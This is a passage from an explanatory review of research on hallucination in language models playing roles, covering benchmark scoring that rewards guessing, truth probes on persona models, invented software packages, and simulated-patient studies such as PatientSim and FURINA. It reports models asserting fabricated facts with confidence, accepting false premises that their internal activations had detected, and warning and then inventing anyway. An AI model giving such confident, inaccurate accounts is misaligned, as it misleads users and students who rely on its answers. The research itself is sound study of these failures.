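Suppose instead that her profile places her birthday in March. Now 31 dates fit and 334 don't, so the model can make an error. But the month is in the prompt, so the model doesn't need any information about her from training. This is more like another of Kalai and colleagues' examples, in which DeepSeek-V3 had to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, even though the word was in the question. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and found the single D.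 Contradicting a persona is probably more like miscounting letters than forgetting a birthday, so a more capable model would plausibly do it less often.

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an answer can therefore expect 0.3 points from a guess and none from abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

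p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.9 an error costs nine points, and the 30% guess has an expected score of −6.

The pressure to guess does no harm when a role-play leaves a detail open, since any fitting answer is acceptable. Kalai and colleagues make an exception for confident falsehoods when a user asks for fiction. Guessing becomes a problem when the character shouldn't know the answer or the prompt forbids additions, as with the simulated patients in *MoBayes*. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a related pressure that doesn't depend on tests with correct answers. Developers often train models on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer confident, fluent replies to hedged ones. That preference could affect a character's lines as easily as an assistant's, although neither paper tested role-play.

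### Signs of not knowing

When a model guesses, its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) may still contain information about how reliable the guess is. Kalai and colleagues cite 2022 research by Saurav Kadavath and others reporting that activations help predict whether an answer is accurate. But a model can fail to act on this information. In a 2026 study by M. Pandey, which Sun and colleagues summarize, components of the network detected a false premise in the user's message, but the model went along with it anyway. So a developer who wants a model to abstain has to make it recognize gaps in its knowledge and also train it to use that recognition when it replies.

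Anyone can check whether a model's answers are inconsistent without looking inside the network, and researchers use such inconsistency to detect hallucinations. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, which showed that it didn't know the date. In role-play, if the character is a baker in one run and a bus driver in the next, her profile probably doesn't specify her occupation, but neither answer is wrong. Agreement between runs is less informative, because a strong association can make the model invent the same job every time.

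In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied whether a model that speaks as somebody else also comes to treat that person's beliefs as true. They used ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, and five typical people of past eras. For each, they collected false claims that the person would have believed, such as that an invisible "luminiferous aether" carries light, and false claims on similar topics that the person would have rejected.

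They then trained a truth probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate whether the model is processing a true or a false statement. On their scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. When given a detailed persona prompt, the main model, Llama 3.3 70B, identified as the character in every test, but its activations separated modern truth from falsehood much as before. Further training on 300 question-and-answer pairs in the character's voice raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05.

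Playing the role had some effect. Under the persona prompt, falsehoods the character would have believed scored higher than those the character would have rejected, for all 15 personas. But the difference was far too small to make the model treat the character's beliefs like established facts.

Sturgeon and colleagues also presented one of these claims as the model's own statement and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model trained on 300 examples stood by the claim only 14.2% of the time. In one example they quote, the model, playing Darwin, asserts that the aether exists and, when challenged, withdraws the claim while staying in character, saying "I confess I am no physicist".

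A more intensive method, Open Character Training, produced a firmer commitment to the character's beliefs. It first trains the model to prefer replies that follow a written description of the character's outlook, then trains it on the character's own reflections. Llama then defended the beliefs 62.3% of the time, and the probe scores for them rose by 0.124. The figures for the smaller Qwen3 8B were 41.6% and 0.089. For comparison, probe scores for false claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28 in a version of Llama with emergent misalignment. In this condition, training on narrow harmful material makes a model misbehave across many subjects.

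Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that probes of this kind may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model treats it as true. Their personas also hold beliefs that are plainly false today, whereas the model has no stored fact about whether the woman's father had a heart attack, so the role has no earlier belief to change. When the model does have a stored fact, a persona prompt apparently leaves most of that knowledge in place, so a character may state facts that the character would not know.

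### Model size and factual questions

A larger model can store more facts, but that doesn't tell us what it does about the facts it lacks. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, measured the two separately with 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software. The models had no search tools, and the prompt told them that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. If c answers are correct, p partly correct and i incorrect, and the model abstains from a questions, then

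accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate covers only questions the model failed to answer correctly. GPT-5 answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model than Anthropic's flagship, answered only 16% correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, less than half GPT-5's share.

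Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with published sizes, accuracy clearly rose with the number of parameters, but the hallucination rate didn't consistently fall. In newer results, too, the most accurate model doesn't have the lowest hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.2 leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' test, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly, which is more than half of those it failed to get right. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, at 8%. Since the rate excludes correct answers, LFM3-1.7B must have given wrong answers to fewer than 8% of all questions. On an earlier board, Artificial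 Analysis listed a 1B model in first place with a rate of 1%.

A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining nearly everything, so these small models aren't necessarily useful sources of facts, but they show that a model doesn't have to be large to abstain. Liquid AI, which makes the LFM models, took an earlier 8B model and added a training stage that rewards it for abstaining from questions beyond its reliable knowledge. According to Interfaze's *LFM2.5 8B A1B*, accuracy rose only from 7.33% to 8.67% between the old and new versions, while the hallucination rate fell from about 93% to 37%. The new version also had more pre-training and a reasoning mode, so the reward may not explain the whole drop, but the total parameter count stayed the same.

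Its net score after these changes was about −25. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* gives −66 for Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, and −23 for DeepSeek v3.2, which has 671 billion parameters. Despite its very limited knowledge, the 8B model came close to a model about 80 times larger on a score that combines knowledge with restraint.

Other tests favour larger models more clearly. *C-FAITH* (2025), a Chinese benchmark, found that hallucination rates fell with size within both the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, in all three question formats. Part of the improvement is probably a gain in accuracy, because one of the formats is single-choice, where a model that knows more will make fewer mistakes even if it has not learned to abstain.

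*KGHaluBench* (2026) compared models of 8B to 32B with larger commercial ones and distinguished failures to recognize the subject of a question from errors in the details. Recognition failures fell from 54.75% in the smaller models to 11.91% in the larger ones, while errors of detail fell much less. The larger models usually identified the subject but still got details wrong. Commercial models also differ from small open ones in their training, so size may not explain all of the improvement.

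### Model size and invented software

Requests for code are a closer parallel to an open persona detail, because a programmer can ask for something that sounds real but isn't. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open models on 270 requests that no program could satisfy. Some were for something impossible, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory, or a program with two contradictory requirements. Others named a software package that nobody had published. A response counted as a hallucination if it introduced something that doesn't exist or can't be true.

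The models hallucinated on 54% of these requests and refused 31%. On 91 similar requests that a program could satisfy, they wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses, so general overcaution doesn't explain the refusals.

| Parameters | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible but nonexistent software | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B or less (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
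| 14B to 32B (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80B or more (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models recognized impossible tasks much more often, but were only somewhat better at noticing that a package didn't exist. A model can learn a theorem from many textbooks and apply it to new cases, but no text states that a package called "dotenv-vault-lite" doesn't exist, and the name follows the same conventions as real ones. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the package as real, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave installation instructions, a list of options and a security tip.

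Newer training methods may account for some of the improvement with size, because the four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024 and the five largest from 2025 and 2026. Dasu and colleagues consider gpt-oss 20B and 120B the cleanest comparison, since both come from the same family and had similar training. Each hallucinated on 46% of the requests. The larger one hallucinated slightly less on impossible tasks (26% against 30%) and about as often on nonexistent software (80% against 79%). DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, did worse overall than the 32B Qwen2.5-Coder.

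More capable models were also more likely to give a warning and then hallucinate anyway. Among the three models that hallucinated least, 29% of hallucinations came with a warning that the thing might not exist or the task might be impossible, compared with 4% for the two that hallucinated most. Models also hallucinated more often when requests were phrased as routine work on internal documentation (64% of requests) than when they came from someone learning the programming language (43%).

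### Which findings apply to characters

The gain in accuracy should help a model play an established character. Placing Hermione Granger at the right school requires information from the books, and larger models generally contain more information. If the pattern in *KGHaluBench* holds for fiction, they will rarely confuse her with somebody else but may still get minor episodes wrong. The advantage is much smaller for a synthesized character such as the woman with chest pain. A larger model has more information about heart disease but no additional facts about her.

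Tests like AA-Omniscience instruct the model to abstain when it doesn't know, so their hallucination rates transfer only to roles with a similar instruction. The rates are relevant to a model playing a patient under a prompt that forbids new symptoms, or to one drafting a real person's memoir. In most role-play, though, the model is expected to answer. Training a small model to abstain might even make it worse at playing an ordinary character, if it made a patient answer "I don't know" when a doctor asked whether she had children.

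The results on software are the most relevant to the risk of contradiction. Suppose the doctor asks the woman, "How long ago did they take out your gallbladder?" The question sounds routine, but it presupposes an operation that her profile rules out, much as a request for an invented package presupposes that the package exists. Nothing in the programmer's request exposes the false assumption, whereas the woman's profile is in the prompt. A large model might therefore correct the doctor as reliably as it rejects a program with contradictory requirements, or it might accept the operation as readily as it accepts a package with a convincing name.

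## Model size and invention in simulated patients

In *PatientSim*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Kyung and colleagues let models fill the gaps in a patient's profile and measured what they added. They counted inventions and contradictions separately, and tested small and large versions of two model families. Their data therefore bear on whether a larger model playing the woman with chest pain would invent less, and whether it would contradict her profile less.

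### How the interviews worked

Kyung and colleagues built 170 profiles from the records of emergency patients with one of five conditions: heart attack, pneumonia, urinary tract infection, intestinal obstruction or stroke. They used 52 of them to test how models handle facts. Each of eight models played all 52 patients, while GPT-4o mini played the doctor and was given only the patient's age, sex and means of arrival. The doctor could ask up to 30 questions before naming the most likely diagnoses, but usually asked about 15.

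All 52 patients had a neutral personality, intermediate English, good recall and no confusion, so a false statement could not count as part of the role, as it might with a forgetful patient.

The small and large pairs were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen2.5 7B and 72B. The other four models were Llama 3.3 70B; a 70B Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason; and two commercial models of undisclosed size, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini also judged all the interviews, including its own. That doesn't affect comparisons within the Llama and Qwen families.

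The eight models didn't all answer the same questions, because the doctor chose each question based on the previous replies. If one patient mentions a bad hip, the doctor may ask three questions about it that other patients don't get.

### Scoring a single sentence

The judge reads the patient's replies one sentence at a time, together with the conversation up to that point. It first sorts each sentence into one of five types: politeness, emotion, inquiry, information, or meta-information, which covers remarks about the conversation or the speaker's own memory. Only sentences classified as information go on to the next step. If the woman with chest pain says "Thank you, doctor", the judge classifies it as politeness and moves on to the next sentence.

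If the simulated patient says "The pain started this morning", the judge picks out which of 23 profile items the sentence mentions, in this case the description of her present illness. It then compares the sentence with each of these items and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or, if neither applies, neutral.

The judge also checks whether the sentence contains any detail that the profile doesn't give. Even small additions count, so "sharp pain" is a new detail if the profile lists only "pain", and "I take aspirin daily" is new if the profile lists aspirin without a frequency. Kyung and colleagues call a sentence with any such detail unsupported. The judge rates the plausibility of an unsupported sentence from 1, if it clearly contradicts the profile or the earlier conversation, to 4, if it fits both well.

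Four of the woman's possible answers might score as follows.

| Sentence | Related item | Comparison | New detail | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The pain started this morning." | Present illness | Entailment | No | Not rated |
| "It's a sharp pain that started this morning." | Present illness | Entailment | Yes | 4 |
| "My father had a heart attack at 60." | Family history | Neutral | Yes | 4 |
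| "They took out my gallbladder ten years ago." | Medical history | Contradiction | Yes | 1 |

In *PatientSim*, a sentence is "supported" if the judge could check it against at least one profile item, even if it turned out to be false. The sentence about the gallbladder is therefore supported, but it is also unsupported because it contains a new detail. This overlap is common. Of the 1,672 information sentences that Llama 3.1 8B produced, the judge counted 1,284 as supported and 826 as unsupported, so at least 438 were both.

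The judge may also treat opposite answers to the same question differently. It treats the profile as complete for allergies, medications, medical devices and family history, so a patient who denies anything unlisted adds nothing new. If the woman's profile lists no illnesses in her family, saying that her father had a heart attack counts as an invention, but saying "Nobody in my family has heart trouble" doesn't, even though a student would rely on either answer.

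For an interview D with sentences s and profile items x₁ … x_K, Kyung and colleagues define the share of accurate sentences as

Entail(D) = Σₛ 1(C(s) = info) × maxₖ (rₖ(s) × 1(NLI(s, xₖ) = entail)) ÷ Σₛ 1(C(s) = info)

1(…) equals 1 if the condition in parentheses holds and 0 otherwise. C(s) is the type of sentence s, rₖ(s) is 1 if the sentence relates to item k and 0 otherwise, and NLI (natural language inference) is the result of comparing the sentence with item k.

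This formula divides by all information sentences, but the published percentages divide only by supported ones. Llama 3.1 8B produced 1,210 entailed sentences, which is 72% of its information sentences and 94% of its supported sentences. The results table lists 94.4% as entailed and the other 5.6% as contradictions.

Because the formula takes a maximum over the profile items, a sentence passes if it matches just one of them. Suppose the woman says, "The pain started this morning, and it's worse than when they took out my gallbladder." The first half matches her profile, so the whole sentence counts as accurate even though she never had the operation. The contradiction rates therefore miss some errors that appear in the same sentence as something true.

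They also miss most conflicts between a patient's own answers, because at this step the judge compares the sentence only with the profile. If the woman says her father had a heart attack and later denies any heart trouble in the family, only the plausibility rating could reflect the conflict, and only if the judge treats the denial as new information.

### Contradictions and inventions by model size

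The rates per 100 information sentences in the table below are calculated from the raw counts that Kyung and colleagues published. They reported the other figures themselves.

| Model | Unsupported (% of information sentences) | Contradictions (% of supported sentences) | Contradictions per 100 information sentences | Plausibility of unsupported sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 3.897 |
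| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.7 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.955 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.3 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 3.862 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 46.8 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 3.928 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 3.963 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 3.911 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 3.929 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 3.953 |

In both families, the larger model contradicted its profile less often, but it didn't always invent less. The unsupported share was eight percentage points lower in the larger Llama 3.1 model than in the smaller one, but slightly higher in the larger Qwen model. Even Llama 3.3 70B, which had the lowest unsupported share of any open model, added something new in almost two sentences out of five.

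The difference in invention nearly disappears when measured per interview, because the larger models said more in each reply. Over the 52 interviews, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 15.9 unsupported sentences per interview and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 15.7. The small Qwen model averaged 13.7 and the large one 16.1. Contradictions fell from 1.4 per interview with Llama 3.1 8B to 0.6 with Llama 3.3 70B. A medical school that switched from the smaller Llama model to the larger one would have simulated patients that invented about as much as before but contradicted their profiles less than half as often.

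The larger models' inventions also fitted the patient better. All the plausibility scores are close to the maximum of 4, so the distance from 4 is more informative than the score itself. That distance falls from 0.103 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.045 for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 0.138 to 0.072 between the smaller and larger Qwen models. For Llama 3.1 8B, between about 3% and 10% of the unsupported sentences fell short of the top rating, depending on whether the imperfect sentences all received a 1 or all received a 3. The range for the 70B model is 1.5% to 4.5%.

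Kyung and colleagues say that the smaller models more often added statements that contradicted the patient's medical history or earlier answers. They suggest that small models may have trouble with long inputs, but did not test this explanation.

The larger models also scored higher on another measure, based on whole interviews. Gemini reconstructed the patient's profile from each finished interview and scored how closely each item matched the original on a four-point scale. The average was 3.24 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.43 for the 70B version, and 3.27 for the smaller Qwen model and 3.40 for the larger one. Within each pair, the interviews covered nearly the same share of the profile, so the larger models didn't score higher by avoiding topics.

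### Sampling error and false alarms

Kyung and colleagues ran each interview once per model and gave no error bars, because repeating the experiment would have cost too much computing time. The published counts allow a rough estimate, which is not in their paper. Llama 3.1 8B contradicted its profile in 74 of 1,672 information sentences and the 70B version did so in 55 of 1,842, or 4.4 and 3.0 per 100. (Multiplying the percentages in the results table gives 4.3 and 2.6 instead, perhaps because those percentages are averages over interviews.)

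If each sentence were an independent trial, the standard error of the difference would be

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two contradiction rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of sentences. This comes to 0.64 per 100 sentences. The observed difference is 1.4, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 2.7. For the Qwen models the difference is 1.3, and the interval runs from just below zero to 2.6. Pooling both families gives a difference of 1.4 and an interval from 0.5 to 2.3.

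The true margins are wider because errors tend to cluster within an interview. A simulated patient that gets the date of an operation wrong may repeat the mistake two questions later. If this clustering doubled the variance, the pooled interval would be about 0.1 to 2.6. Together, the two families give fair evidence that larger models contradict their profiles less, but neither family would be convincing alone.

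Llama 3.3 70B contradicted its profile in 1.5 of every 100 information sentences, half the rate of Llama 3.1 70B. The two models are the same size, so some other change between the releases had about as much effect as the nearly ninefold increase in size from 8B to 70B.

Some of the contradictions were false alarms. Kyung and colleagues examined the contradictions from Llama 3.3 70B. The most common kind, with eight cases, concerned pain. Some of these patients had come to the hospital in pain that had stopped by the time staff recorded a score of zero, so an accurate account of the visit could conflict with the score. Six cases concerned marital status. Some profiles listed a patient as widowed and also as caring for a spouse, so any answer about the marriage would contradict one of the entries. In other cases, a patient described a symptom as sudden when it had begun suddenly two weeks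 earlier. Kyung and colleagues considered the contradictions minor and clinically insignificant.

They published no such analysis for the smaller models, but the plausibility ratings suggest that many of those models' contradictions were also less than blatant. A rating of 1 is three points below the maximum, and the 826 unsupported sentences from Llama 3.1 8B fell about 85 points short of a perfect total, so at most 28 of them can have received a 1. The judge had flagged 74 contradictions from this model. The remaining contradictions either contained no new detail, and so went unrated, or received a higher rating from the same judge. By the same calculation, at most 11 sentences from the 70B model received a 1. The small model may therefore have made more clear errors than the large one, but both numbers are upper limits, and the true counts could be much lower.

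### Checks by people

Kyung and colleagues tested the judge, Gemini, on 411 sentences from ten further interviews, which they labelled by hand. Gemini found 86% of the sentences that contained new information, and 84% of the sentences it flagged did contain some. Its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out, so the overall unsupported shares should be about right even if many individual judgments are wrong. GPT-4o, the other candidate judge, was slightly more precise but found only 64% of the sentences with new information. It would have flagged only about 70% as many sentences as Gemini, so every model would have seemed to invent much less.

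Gemini also matched the human labels in 98% of cases when distinguishing entailment from contradiction. Because contradictions are rare, this check gives little information about how many Gemini missed. At the rates in the main experiment, the 382 information sentences in the sample would contain between 6 and 17 contradictions, so a judge that never detected one would still be right about 95% of the time.

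Four general practitioners rated the plausibility of the unsupported sentences from Llama 3.3 70B. Each read 39 interviews containing about 616 such sentences, and three of the four rated every sentence. Their average ratings ranged from 3.78 to 3.99, with an overall mean of 3.91. Agreement was measured with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement and suits ratings concentrated in one category. It was high among the clinicians (0.85 to 0.97) and between each clinician and Gemini (0.88 to 0.96).

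The clinicians spent about six minutes on each interview, including the time to read the profile and the conversation, which leaves at most 23 seconds per unsupported sentence. They may have missed a subtle conflict with something the patient had said ten questions earlier. They also rated only Llama 3.3 70B's responses, so the finding that smaller models invent less plausible details rests entirely on Gemini's ratings.

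### Convincing patients and accurate patients

In a separate test with 108 other profiles, Gemini scored how well the models conveyed a patient's personality, command of English, memory and confusion, and how realistic the patient seemed overall. Average scores, on a four-point scale, depended more on model family than on size. The larger model did slightly better within both the Llama 3.1 family (3.60 for 70B, 3.54 for 8B) and the Qwen2.5 family (3.46 for 72B, 3.34 for 7B). But Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than Qwen2.5 72B, and DeepSeek's 70B model came last with 3.31.

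The models differed most with unpleasant patients. Llama 3.3 70B scored a perfect 4.00 for playing distrustful patients, while Qwen2.5 72B scored 1.71, slightly less than its 7B version. Kyung and colleagues suspect that safety training makes such roles harder to play because it discourages hostile replies. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than Qwen2.5 72B for playing its roles but contradicted its profiles more often, so a student can't judge a simulated patient's accuracy from how lifelike it seems.

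The test of facts used only calm patients with good memories, so it doesn't show how often models contradict the profile when they play a confused or forgetful patient. *VeriSim* objects that *PatientSim* relies on the prompt alone to keep such patients faithful to their records, which makes contradictions less likely but can't rule them out. The prompt also tells patients to play down, exaggerate or deny medical information where their personality or confusion calls for it.

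Intended falsehoods of this kind can harm a diagnosis more than an occasional contradiction does. When Llama 3.3 70B played overly positive patients, who play down their symptoms, the doctor model included the right condition among its five most likely diagnoses in 38% of interviews, compared with 71% for neutral patients. Human clinicians, who could name up to three diagnoses, were right in 69% of interviews with overly positive patients and 83% with neutral ones. The patient groups were small and had different illnesses, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

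*VeriSim* also criticizes the source of the profiles, the MIMIC-IV database, which it describes as consisting mainly of intensive-care admissions. Many of these patients, it says, were sedated or on ventilators and couldn't have spoken to a doctor. The objection mostly doesn't apply to *PatientSim*, because Kyung and colleagues selected emergency visits and excluded records that mentioned a coma or an altered mental state. Of their final 170 patients, 95 had walked in.

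*Think Like a Doctor* raises the more relevant problem that *PatientSim*'s patients often give enough detail for a diagnosis. If a profile lists only "pain", a model can easily add such details, for example what makes the pain better or worse. The vaguer patients in *Think Like a Doctor* might therefore also invent less, but the paper tested diagnosis and realism, not the rate of invention.

### Other tests of simulated patients

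In *A Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT)–Powered Chatbot as a Simulated Patient* (Holderried, Stegemann–Philipps and colleagues, 2024), 28 students in Germany interviewed a patient played by GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The patient was a fictitious 48-year-old office worker with nausea, weight loss and constant tiredness. The model made up 56% of its answers to questions the patient's script didn't cover, but only 1% of its answers to questions the script did cover.

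Holderried and colleagues rated 98% of all answers as plausible. Implausible answers were more common among those that used invented information (11 of 140) than among those that repeated something explicit in the script (2 of 578). One author gave most of these ratings and consulted a second when in doubt.

Half of the 14 mildly implausible answers made the patient sound more virtuous than he was. He was overweight and had failed at several diets, but when students asked how he ate, he tended to describe a balanced diet. The script didn't specify his eating habits, and the model invented habits that matched popular advice about food rather than his history.

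One of the two worst answers had a different cause. The script gave the patient's fluid intake as four to five litres a day, an important sign of high blood sugar. When a student asked how much he drank in a week, the simulated patient answered 10 to 12 litres instead of 28 to 35. The daily figure was in the prompt, so the error resembles DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". A more capable model would probably avoid it.

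Holderried and colleagues tested one model on one case, so their results can't be used to compare models by size. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models and avoided a weakness of *PatientSim* by giving them all the same questions, taken from conversations between doctors and patients at a Chinese gastroenterology clinic. Its 591 cases began with 150 real patients, and a language model generated variations that people then checked.

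The judge, Qwen2.5-14B, scored factual consistency from 1 to 5. Qwen2.5 72B scored 3.896, only 0.10 higher than Qwen2.5 7B (3.795), despite having ten times as many parameters. DeepSeek-V3, which is several times larger still, scored 3.883. Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.515, which is 0.28 below Qwen2.5 7B, but the conversations were in Chinese, which may have put it at a disadvantage. When Jiang and colleagues had Qwen2.5 7B compose each reply in three stages, beginning with the medical facts, it scored 3.918, higher than the 72B model without the stages.

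These scores are consistent with *PatientSim*'s finding that larger models are somewhat more accurate and that other differences between models matter at least as much. They can't show whether the larger models invented less, because a single score covers wrong medical information, hallucinations and contradictions together. Jiang and colleagues also used the real patients' replies as the correct answers, so a model might lose points for a harmless invention that differed from the real patient's reply.

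In *GPAgentBench-2K*, published in August 2026, two senior doctors reviewed 32 conversations in which GPT-4o mini played patients from general-practice records, half of them with difficult personas such as poor recall or confusion. The doctors checked whether all the clinical information in each of the patient's turns agreed with the record. They had to fail any turn with unsupported or contradictory content, and they passed 96.9% of turns. Only one model played the patients, so this check also gives no comparison by size.

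In *PatientSim*, the same GPT-4o mini added new details in 42.8% of its information sentences, whereas the physicians objected to only 3.1% of turns. Most of the gap probably comes from what each test counts as an invention. Gemini had instructions to flag "sharp pain" when the profile listed only "pain", and few physicians would object to that. If so, most of the unsupported sentences in *PatientSim* are small embellishments, and inventions as consequential as a father's heart attack occur in far fewer than 42.8% of information sentences. The prompts and records also differed, and the physicians automatically passed greetings and other turns without clinical information, which *PatientSim* leaves out of its percentages.

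## Model size and errors in fictional characters

A larger model may do better with established characters because it retains more of the books they come from, but *PatientSim* had no such characters. Half the characters in *FURINA* are established and half are synthesized. Wu, Jiang and colleagues presented it in October 2025 with results for several model families, including three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and two of Meta's Llama 3.1.

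### Characters in borrowed scenes

The benchmark, FURINA-Bench, has ten characters for English and ten for Chinese. The established characters include Harry Potter, King Lear and the Monkey King. The synthesized ones include Zero, a 24-year-old fugitive who can't feel emotion, and Memnos, a seven-foot crystalline being that stores memories.

To build the test, Wu and colleagues placed these characters in scenes from 180 books and had language models play everyone present. In one scene, Miles Ryan, a small-town sheriff from a Nicholas Sparks novel, is on a whaling ship with Starbuck and Stubb from *Moby-Dick*. The researchers then selected 7,181 moments when the test character had to speak, 2,892 in English and 4,289 in Chinese.

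At each position, the tested model receives the character's profile, the setting and the conversation so far, and writes a single sentence. Unlike in *PatientSim*, every model continues the same conversations. But other models wrote the character's earlier lines, so the test can't measure how consistent a model stays with facts it invented itself.

In the whaling scene, Miles says he has spent two years hunting down the person who killed his wife. According to his profile, she died in a hit-and-run two years earlier, but the profile doesn't mention a hunt. The line is an invention if judged by the profile alone, but Miles does look for the driver in the novel, so the model may have remembered the detail.

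### How the benchmark counts errors

Each position tests one of five qualities, two of which concern errors. Context reliance is whether the reply agrees with the profile, the scene and the conversation. Factual recall is whether the reply correctly uses facts that the prompt leaves out but the model is expected to supply, such as Harry Potter's Hogwarts house.

GPT-4.1 also writes a reply at each position, then acts as the LLM judge and compares its own reply with the tested model's. It makes the comparison twice, swapping the order of the replies, and explains each verdict. Another model, Qwen2.5 32B, checks whether each explanation attributes hallucination to the tested model, in words such as "fabrication" or "made-up". Wu and colleagues count an error only if both explanations do.

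If the judge calls a plausible, harmless detail made-up, this measure counts it as much as a contradiction of the profile. The measure also doesn't distinguish, as *CHARM* does, between a model that missed a limit on what the character knows and one that recognized the limit but ignored it.

Requiring the judge to flag an error in both verdicts reduces false alarms but also misses real errors. If the judge flagged a real error 70% of the time, and its two verdicts were independent, only 49% of real errors would count. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.63 with human scores on 400 samples, but that comparison tested which reply was better and did not check the hallucination counts.

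The published error rates have misleading names. The rate for "synthesized characters" comes from the context-reliance positions and the rate for "established characters" from the factual-recall positions, but both sets appear to include all the characters. The English percentages, for example, all correspond to whole numbers of errors out of 619 or 539 positions, which together make up 40% of the English test, the share expected for two of five qualities.

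### Error rates by model size

The table gives the rates without reasoning mode. The numbers of positions are inferred from the percentages. Wu and colleagues left Llama out of the Chinese test because it had limited training in Chinese.

| Type of error | Positions | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context ("synthesized"), English | 619 | 2.91% | 5.49% | 4.04% | 4.36% | 3.07% |
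| Facts ("established"), English | 539 | 6.86% | 6.68% | 6.31% | 4.45% | 3.15% |
| Context ("synthesized"), Chinese | 1,019 | 6.67% | 5.10% | 6.18% | – | – |
| Facts ("established"), Chinese | 754 | 5.31% | 3.32% | 5.84% | – | – |

Only the English factual error rate falls steadily as Qwen3 gets larger, and by just half a percentage point. The 32B model made almost twice as many English context errors as the 8B model.

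Much of this variation could be chance. If each position is an independent trial, the 95% interval for the 2.6-point difference between the 8B and 32B models on English context is 0.4 to 4.8, and the interval for the rise in Chinese factual errors from 32B to 235B is 0.4 to 4.6. Both intervals narrowly exclude zero, but this is weak evidence because the four Qwen3 rows allow 12 comparisons between two sizes.

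Adding up the four rows gives a more precise estimate. Out of 2,931 positions, the 8B model made 163 errors (5.6%), the 32B model 147 (5.0%) and the 235B model 166 (5.7%). The largest model's error rate is 0.1 percentage points higher than the smallest's, with an interval from −1.1 to 1.3. The largest model might still make slightly fewer errors than the smallest, but a reduction of more than about a fifth is unlikely. These intervals are approximate, because errors may cluster around particular characters and all the models answered at the same positions.

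The larger Llama model made fewer errors of both types than the smaller one, with a combined total of 36 out of 1,158 (3.1%) compared with 51 (4.4%). The interval for this difference runs from −0.3 to 2.8 points, so the result isn't conclusive on its own. But the larger model's contradiction rate in *PatientSim* was also about 30% lower, although the two tests count different things.

### Reasoning mode

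Reasoning mode increased Qwen3's errors in all 12 comparisons (three sizes, two types of error and two languages). The 235B model had the largest increase, from 4.04% to 11.47% on English context, or from 25 errors to 71. Across all sizes and tests, the error rate rose from 5.4% to 8.9%. Larger models still had no advantage with reasoning on, as the combined rates were 8.3% for the 8B model, 9.1% for the 32B model and 9.2% for the 235B model.

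Wu and colleagues attribute the increase to longer thinking and bolder replies. They also suggest that reasoning makes models rely more on knowledge of a character from training and less on the prompt. The role-play scores, which measure reply quality, are consistent with this suggestion. Without reasoning, the 32B model scored about 4 points higher on established English characters than on synthesized ones, and with reasoning the gap was about 12 points. But its score for synthesized characters also rose, from 12.4 to 21.1, so reasoning did not simply weaken its use of the prompt.

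Reasoning had mixed effects in other developers' models. With reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet made fewer errors in Chinese, where its context errors fell from 3.83% to 2.06% and its factual errors from 4.51% to 2.39%, but its English rates rose slightly. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base as DeepSeek-V3, made fewer errors than V3 in Chinese (3.43% against 7.65% for context and 3.05% against 8.75% for facts) but more factual errors in English (7.98% against 4.45%). OpenAI's o3, which always reasons, stayed below 3% on all four measures. Reasoning therefore doesn't have to increase errors, and its effect probably depends on how the developer trained the model to reason.

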